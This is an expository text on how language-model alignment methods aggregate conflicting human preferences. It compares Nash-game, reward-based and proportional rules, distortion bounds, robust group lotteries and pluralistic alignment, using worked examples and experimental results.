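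For populations A and B, each of the three bounds is 0.40. They add up to 1.2, so they don't determine the shares exactly. These bounds can't be tightened, because any three shares that add up to 1 with none above 0.40 fit the votes. With more than three responses, some combinations of shares that satisfy the bounds may not fit any population of consistent rankers. Kim and colleagues also describe the possible shares exactly, but their description is hard to compute, while the simple bounds need only one number per response.

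Their basic rule gives each response a probability proportional to its bound:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(y').

Since no response's first-choice share exceeds its bound, each response's probability is at least 1/Σu(y') times that share. Developers can calculate this factor from the votes. In the 45/35/20 population, the factor is 1 and the rule outputs exactly (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). In populations A and B, the factor is about 0.83 and the rule gives each response a probability of one third, as the game does.

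The guarantee weakens when many contests are close. If all M responses tie with one another, any method gives some response a probability of at most 1/M, and that response could be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half. So no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population, or 2 percent with 100 responses. The rule always achieves 2/M, because the bounds of any two responses add up to at most 1 and all M bounds therefore add up to at most M/2.

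### Four requirements

Kim and colleagues justify the rule with four axioms. Monotonicity means a response can't become less likely when people move it up in their rankings and change nothing else. Pareto efficiency, as they define it, means that if everyone prefers y to y', y is at least as likely as y'. Population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. Because α may depend on the population, the weakest version of this axiom requires only coverage, meaning that every response someone ranks first has some chance of being produced, while α = 1 requires full proportionality. The fourth axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what the people who favour a response can gain by misreporting their rankings. However they vote, their favourite's probability can't exceed a fixed increasing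 linear function of their share of the population, and this limit reaches 1 only when they are the whole population.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulation | Pairwise votes are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda score (reward-based) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery (the game) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
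| Probabilities proportional to u | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The game is vulnerable to manipulation because a group can create a cycle by lying. Suppose the groups that favour y1, y2 and y3 make up about 34.3, 32.3 and 33.3 percent of the population, and each group splits evenly between the two responses it doesn't favour. Then y1 narrowly beats both rivals, and the game outputs it every time. If the third group pretends that all its members prefer y2 to y1, then y2 beats y1 by about 66 to 34, while y1 still beats y3 and y3 still beats y2, each with 50.5 percent. In this cycle, the game outputs y3 about 94 percent of the time, up from 0, and y1 and y2 about 3 percent each. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, the same lie raises y3 only from about 33 to 37 percent.

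Kim and colleagues prove that under their rule a group with population share w cannot push its favourite's output probability above (1 + w)/2. This worst-case limit is loose, since it is two thirds for a group with one third of the population. Under a tighter bound, a group that makes up no more than half the population cannot push its favourite's probability above one half if the favourite's lowest vote share is at most one half.

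The rule's output depends on how many paraphrases the candidates include, a weakness that the four axioms don't cover. Suppose 60 percent of people favour answer A and 40 percent favour answer B. With one wording of each, the rule gives A 60 percent and B 40 percent. If B comes in three wordings that tie, each has a bound of 0.40. Together with A's 0.60, the bounds then add up to 1.8, so A falls to a third of the output and B rises to two thirds. Developers would therefore have to group responses by content before applying the rule. The unregularised game outputs A every time with either set of candidates.

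### Trading proportionality against majorities

No rule can be proportional, even in the weak sense of coverage, and also always select a Condorcet winner. Two responses are enough to prove it: if 60 percent prefer y1, selecting the Condorcet winner means never giving y2, which is the favourite of the other 40 percent. For developers who want something in between, Kim and colleagues add a parameter β ≥ 0 to their rule:

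π(y) ∝ u(y)·exp(β·u(y)).

At β = 0, this is the original rule. As β grows, the output concentrates on the response whose lowest vote share against any other response is highest. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that response, because it is the only one whose lowest vote share is above one half.

β may have to be large before the output concentrates on one response. If a Condorcet winner beats each of nine rivals with 55 percent support, and the rivals tie with one another, β has to reach about 42 before the winner gets 90 percent of the probability. A large β also removes the mixture when there is a cycle. In the 45/35/20 population, the probability of y1 approaches 1, although y1 loses to y3. Raising β therefore moves the policy from proportionality towards a majority rule that differs from the game's equilibrium and settles on one response unless several tie for the highest bound.

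### The experiments with films, colours and text

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and calculated the policies without training a language model. They measured each policy's win rate against a randomly chosen film and its level of proportional alignment, which is the smallest ratio, across films, of the probability the policy gives a film to the share of people who rank that film first.

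| Policy | Win rate | Proportional alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | 77.8% | 0 |
| Game | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional to u (β = 0) | 59.9% | 0.487 |
| Very large β | 77.8% | 0 |

At β = 0, every film appeared at least about half as often as its share of first choices. The bounds averaged 0.189, which for 20 films guarantees only about 0.26 times that share. A group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 0.061 under the reward-based method, 0.012 under the game and 0.0009 under the new rule with β = 1.

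The win rate against a uniformly random film is the Borda score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the reward-based method is bound to do well on it. The alignment level is a minimum, so it is zero whenever even one person's favourite film never appears. The game's score of zero therefore means that its output left out at least one person's favourite, but it doesn't measure how far the rest of the output was from proportional.

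For language models, u is harder to compute because it is a minimum over all the responses a model could give. Kim and colleagues train a selector to find the rival most likely to beat a given response, then train the policy towards the probabilities implied by the resulting estimates of u. They applied this to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared it with DPO. They left NLHF, the game-based method, out of these text experiments because it can't learn from a fixed dataset.

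In the first test, which used 1,000 simulated people, the model answered ten versions of a question about its favourite colour, choosing from ten colours. In the other two tests, 80 percent of simulated people wanted one kind of answer and 20 percent wanted another. The expertise test used answers for primary-school pupils and for doctoral students, and the style test used friendly and unfriendly answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for these two tests and later classified the trained model's output. Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, followed by the alignment level.

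| Test | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6%, 0.088 | 68.8%, 0.024 | 84.3%, 0.0003 | 85.7%, 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1%, 0.143 | 76.1%, 0.142 | 76.4%, 0.127 | 77.0%, 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0%, 0.501 | 84.3%, 0.420 | 85.3%, 0.364 | 84.8%, 0.379 |

The changes in the colour results are too large for the formula to explain, though Kim and colleagues take them as confirming that β controls the trade-off. Raising β from 0 to 0.0001 changes the ratio between any two probabilities by at most 0.01%, yet the measured alignment fell by almost three quarters. Raising β to 1 can lower the exact policy's alignment level by a factor of at most 2.7, but the measured drop was about 300-fold. With ten colours, the exact rule at β = 0 also guarantees an alignment level of at least 0.2, more than twice what the trained model reached. The training procedure must therefore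 have affected the output much more than the rule's own probabilities did.

In the expertise test, the advantage over DPO was small. If the smaller group was the underrepresented one, an alignment level of 0.143 means about 3 percent of answers suited it instead of 20 percent. For style, the figure would be about 10 percent, against 8 percent with DPO. Kim and colleagues call the results initial evidence that the method scales and note that measuring proportionality in a language model is still an open problem.

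### When most people reject someone's favourite

A proportional policy sometimes gives responses that almost everyone dislikes. If 10 percent of people rank a response first and the other 90 percent rank it last, an exactly proportional policy gives it 10 percent of the time, while the game never outputs it. Whether this is a flaw depends on the prompt. Serving the minority some of the time seems reasonable for a question about which film to watch. But for a question about the safe dose of a medicine, if the 10 percent are mistaken, the policy would give their wrong answer to one user in ten.

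Proportionality in this sense also gives no weight to compromise answers, because it counts only first choices. Suppose 45 percent of people rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3, 45 percent rank y3 ≻ y2 ≻ y1, and the remaining 10 percent put y2 first and split evenly between the other two. Then y2 beats each rival with 55 percent of the vote, and nobody ranks it last. Random dictatorship outputs y2 only 10 percent of the time, so a majority would prefer y2 to the answer given in the other 90 percent of cases. The rule of Kim and colleagues gives y2 a larger share, about 38 percent, and the others 31 percent each. The share is larger because the votes would also fit a population in which many more people favour y2, not because the rule rewards compromise itself.

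Because of that uncertainty, the rule can also output a response less often than one that fewer people prefer and fewer people rank first. In another of their examples, 60 percent of people prefer y1 to y2, and y1 is the favourite of 30 percent while y2 is the favourite of 10 percent. The lowest vote shares are 0.3 for y1, 0.4 for y2 and 0.6 for y3, so the rule outputs y2 about 31 percent of the time and y1 only 23 percent. The votes are also consistent with a population in which 40 percent favour y2 and nobody favours y1, and the rule has to allow for it. Kim and colleagues want to extend their approach to people's lower-ranked preferences, which would let a widely acceptable second choice count.

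## How different groups of people fare under the mixture

We can also look at what each group of people receives from a mixture, instead of comparing its probabilities with shares of opinion. In the earlier example, 45 percent of people rank y1 ≻ y2 ≻ y3 (group 1), 35 percent rank y2 ≻ y3 ≻ y1 (group 2) and 20 percent rank y3 ≻ y1 ≻ y2 (group 3). The game outputs y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Group 2 gets its first choice only 10 percent of the time and its last choice 60 percent of the time. Group 3 is smaller but does better, getting its first choice 30 percent of the time and its last choice 10 percent of the time.

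### Group outcomes in the worked example

Suppose a person gets 2 points from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last. The table gives the average points for each group under several policies.

| Policy | Group 1 (45%) | Group 2 (35%) | Group 3 (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Always y1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Always y2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.15 |
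| Equal thirds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shares of first choices: (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

Always answering y2, as the fully optimised reward-tuned model does, gives the highest average number of points. This is true by construction, because that average is the Borda score. But group 3 then gets its last choice every time.

The game's mixture has the same average score as choosing a response uniformly at random. A response earns one point from a person for each rival that person ranks below it, so a policy's average score is the sum of its win rates against all the responses, minus the half win counted when a response ties with itself. When the equilibrium includes every response, each of those win rates is exactly one half, so the average equals that of a random choice. An equilibrium policy never averages less than a random choice, because it wins at least half its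 comparisons with any response.

The equilibrium guarantees that no alternative policy wins more than half its comparisons with it, but only on average over the whole population. Results for individual groups can differ widely. Against a model that always answers y2, the mixture wins 65 percent of comparisons judged by group 1, 5 percent of those judged by group 2 and 95 percent of those judged by group 3, with ties counted as half. Weighted by group size, these rates average exactly 50 percent.

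Assigning points by rank also treats the step from first to second choice as equal to the step from second to last, and as equally important to everyone. Suppose instead that group 1 values its first choice, y1, at 1 and its second and last choices at 0.1 and 0, while the other groups value their first, second and last choices at 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The rankings are the same as before, so neither method's output changes. The average value is 0.46 for always answering y1, about 0.30 for the game's mixture and 0.08 for always answering y2.

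A mixture can never have a higher average value than the best single response, because its value is a weighted average of the values of the individual responses. If developers knew how strongly people felt about each response, they could maximise the average without mixing. When they don't know, mixing can still help by limiting the loss from choosing the wrong response.

### How much average utility a method can lose

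*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst possible loss of this kind. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it can lose half the achievable utility.

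Gölz and colleagues assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's own utility and σ is the logistic function. The number β, which is unrelated to the β in Kim and colleagues' rule, measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. Different people can have entirely different utilities. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of the game's equilibrium is at most

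(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For reward-based fine-tuning with no limit on departures from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression. They also show that the reward-based distortion is always strictly worse than the game's when there are at least three responses, and at least about β when β is large.

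| β | Chance of choosing the better response, utility gap of 1 | Same, utility gap of 0.1 | Bound for the game | Upper bound for reward-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for the game bounds the logistic curve with two straight lines, which is possible because the curve is steepest where two utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. The win rate of x over y therefore exceeds one half by at most β(L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)), where U is average utility, L is 1/4 and ℓ is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. This bound is linear, so it also holds for mixtures. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility, so L·U(equilibrium) must be at least ℓ·U(best). The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, the expression above. The proof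 for the reward-based method has to use the straight-line bound twice, so the factor is squared.

The difference between the methods can be much larger when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c. As an illustration, let β be 5, and suppose 95 percent of people value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 5 percent value b at 1 and a and c at 0. The reference policy gives a and b about equally often and almost never gives c, and the limit on departures lets training shift probability freely between a and b but not to c. People choose a over b about 69 percent of the time, and a's average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.05 for b.

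Suppose, however, that c appears in the comparison data 50 times as often as a or b. The scores of a and b then depend mostly on how they do against c. Against c, b wins 5.6 percent of the time and a only 4.2 percent, because the small minority strongly prefers b to c. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, and the reward-tuned model gives b almost every time. The game uses the direct comparison between a and b and gives a. In cases like this, the distortion of the reward-based method can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the developers' choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated. The game's distortion has the same bound as it did without the constraint.

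This failure depends on a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the reference policy tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the reward-based method can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with a penalty, the game's guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore weak if all of those policies are poor.

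Worst-case bounds also don't determine which method does better in a given population. Always answering y2 beat the mixture when the groups' points were 2, 1 and 0, but did much worse when group 1 had the strongest feelings. The bound becomes infinite as β grows, so it gives no guarantee for people who always follow their rankings, like those in the worked example. Their choices show developers only the order of their preferences, whereas partly random choices also give some information about strength of feeling, because people choose more consistently when they care more.

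### Why pairwise votes limit every method

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person judges only one pair of responses, no method can guarantee lower distortion than the game does once there are many responses. This is because very different populations can produce identical votes.

This example again uses β = 5, with 100 responses, one of which is special. About 20 percent of people value the special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 percent value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special response, while the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. With the right group sizes, the special response gets exactly 50 percent of the vote against every other response. The other responses also tie with one another, because everyone is indifferent between them.

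The special response has an average utility of about 0.20, and each of the others has about 0.08. But every pair in the data is an even split, so the votes don't show which response is special, and collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't change that. Any method's choice is therefore a guess, and its average utility will almost always be close to 0.08, about 40% of the best.

If people judge more than one pair each, a method could use patterns within each person's answers, but neither the game nor the standard reward-based method does. If a response loses to all the others, both methods give it at most an equal share of the probability. Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to any method that does this, however many pairs each person judges.

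The problem is worse for anyone who wants to know whether a group is being badly served. Suppose two responses tie. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the population might love the first and hate the second while the other half feels the reverse. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, so developers can't use such data to choose a response that is acceptable to everyone over one that divides people. They also say that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people under mild structural conditions, and that in another model, asking people to pick the best of three is enough. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

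### Groups hidden by the average

Even a perfect distortion score would not protect every group. Suppose 51 percent of people get utility 1 from y1 and 0 from y2, and the other 49 percent have the opposite utilities. The game always outputs y1. This policy gives the highest average utility, so the distortion is 1, but the other 49 percent get utility 0.

Khalaf and colleagues found a similar problem on the LMArena leaderboard. The maximal lottery on the pooled votes gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model did considerably worse with users writing in some languages than in others. The margins that determine a maximal lottery are averages over groups, so a large group's strong preference can outweigh a small group's opposition.

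Their alternative, the robust lottery, starts with a separate table of margins for each group and pools the tables by giving each group a weight. The developers choose a number ρ between 0 and 1 and allow up to that fraction of the total weight to move between groups. For each lottery, they find the worst expected margin against any opponent under any allowed weights, and the robust lottery is the one whose worst margin is least bad. Setting ρ to 0 gives an ordinary maximal lottery, while setting it to 1 allows all the weight to fall on one group, so the lottery protects whichever group would do worst.

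The definition also applies to responses. In the 45/35/20 example, setting ρ to 0.1 changes the output from (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) to about (0.61, 0.18, 0.21). If ρ is 1, the model gives each response a third of the time. Counting ties as half, members of each group then prefer the model's answer to their own favourite in one comparison in six, whereas group 2 does so in only one in twenty under the ordinary mixture.

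At ρ = 1, however, the sizes of the groups no longer matter. If one percent of people formed a fourth group with its own favourite response, that response would get a quarter of the probability. The result therefore depends heavily on which groups the developers recognise. Smaller values of ρ are a compromise between protecting small groups and weighting groups by size.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on LMArena votes, grouped by prompt language, and on HUMAINE, a collection of pairwise preferences, grouped by participants' reported ethnicity. They calculated the lotteries from 80 percent of the votes and tested them on the rest. On both datasets, increasing ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. On LMArena, it also reduced the gap in win rates between the votes used to calculate the lotteries and the held-out votes, from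 about 6 percentage points to about 2. One robust lottery for LMArena divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

These lotteries choose between models, so the results don't show how well the method would choose between responses. The mathematics carries over to a short list of responses to one prompt, if developers have enough votes to estimate a separate table for each group. But Khalaf and colleagues solve for the lottery directly with a linear program, which developers couldn't do for every text a language model might write. Language groups on LMArena also send different prompts, and a model may write better in English than in Polish, so differences between the groups' votes may reflect the quality of the answers they saw as much as their tastes.

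### Different mixtures for different groups

A robust lottery still gives everyone the same mixture. If a developer knows something about the user, the model can use a different mixture for each group. In the worked example, a model given each user's group could give everyone their first choice, so each person would get 2 points instead of an average of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for doing this when groups overlap. If every user belonged to exactly one group, developers could solve a separate game for each group. But a user may be young, a parent and an expert, and can get only one answer. Solving a separate game for every combination of groups would leave very few votes for each game.

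Their algorithm keeps a mixture and a weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixtures. After each comparison, it updates the mixtures and weights of that user's groups, so one vote can count for several groups. The final policy is an average over all the rounds. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough votes, no fixed mixture would be much preferred to this policy within any group. Each group then gets the same distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favourite that the policy is allowed to give every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

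They tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treating the ratings as utilities and simulating one comparison per person for training. One of the six overlapping groups contained everyone, and the others were defined by characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and gender. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. For each policy, they calculated the distortion for the worst-served group, relative to the best fixed mixture for that group.

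| Policy | Coffee ratings | Simulated ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific mixtures | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF, one mixture for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform mixture, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-served group under the ordinary game fared worse than the worst-served group would have under a uniform random choice. The game raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. In the second test, the uniform random choice did badly, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong, so it gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

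Both studies were exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the average, so group-specific mixtures may be less useful for groups chosen without regard to their preferences. They calculated mixtures over a few fixed options instead of training a language model, and the personas' ratings may not resemble those of real people. But the coffee ratings came from people, and they show that a game can improve the average while making some groups worse off.

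In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) introduce NashEval, a method that learns a function to predict an equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a user group. Most contexts have votes on only a few pairs, so NashEval estimates the missing margins from other contexts and corrects for errors in those estimates. They tested it on choosing between ten language models for each of 8,742 prompts, with simulated preferences from three judges. The best opponent for each prompt had an average margin of 0.380 against NashEval's choice (a win rate of about 69 percent) and 0.423 against a single maximal lottery for all prompts (about 71 percent). Against a true equilibrium, no opponent would win more than 50 percent on average. The contexts in their real-world tests were prompts and driving scenarios, so the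 experiments don't measure how user groups would fare.

Any group-specific equilibrium has the original problem on a smaller scale. The group as a whole prefers no alternative to it, but a minority within the group can still get its last choice every time.

### One random answer or several views

Supporters of randomising argue that when preferences form a cycle, no response is clearly the group's choice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the output should then reflect the lack of agreement, as it did in their colour experiment, instead of settling on one answer by accident of training. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from a mixture preserves diversity over repeated use and counteracts the tendency of tuned models to repeat a few high-scoring answers. They consider this particularly valuable in creative work.

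The fairness argument is strongest when the groups are equal in size, as in that experiment. It is weaker for the game's output in an uneven cycle, where a small group can get its favourite more often than a larger one. Someone who thinks each view deserves a fair chance would presumably prefer equal probabilities or probabilities proportional to support. The mixture Halpern and colleagues have in mind also differs from the game's equilibrium. It comes from several reward models that represent different segments of the population, and a developer could weight them by segment size.

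The main objection is that a person who asks a question usually sees one answer. Diversity across a million conversations doesn't help a user who gets their last choice and never learns that other people get different answers. A member of group 2 who asked ten separate questions with the same pattern of preferences would have about a 65 percent chance of getting their favourite at least once, but for a single important decision the chance would be 10 percent.

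Sorensen and others distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model in their 2024 paper *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives different answers at rates that match a population. Randomising is closest to the distributional kind, although the game's probabilities generally don't match the population's. The objection about single answers doesn't apply to Overton or steerable models, because each user either sees several views or gets one suited to them.

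Developers can present several views and still use the game, because an answer that sets out several views is itself a possible response. Suppose y4 sets out all three views in the 45/35/20 example, and everyone ranks it just below their favourite. It then beats y1 by 55 to 45, y2 by 65 to 35 and y3 by 80 to 20. As the Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, and everyone gets their second choice out of four. The same would happen in any population where everyone ranks the balanced answer second and each view is the favourite of less than half the people.

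But if everyone ranked y4 just above their last choice, perhaps because they found it long or evasive, it would lose to all three and never appear in the mixture. The outcome depends on how raters rank balanced answers and on whether the model produces any for them to judge. When a majority prefers the balanced answer to each single view, there is little reason to choose randomly between the single views.

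Adapting to the user has different drawbacks. It requires knowing or inferring the user's preferences, and the inference may be wrong, especially if it relies on the typical preferences of a demographic group. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and cite calls to limit personalisation. On a factual question, giving each group the answer it prefers could mean telling some people something false.

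The best choice seems to depend on the task. If a question is about a contested moral issue, the model can explain several positions, and if a user has asked for a certain style of writing, the model can adapt to it. Randomising makes most sense when the user wants a single result, such as a name for a character or an opening line for a story, and has given no hint of their taste. It does little harm in those cases, because someone who dislikes the result can ask for another.
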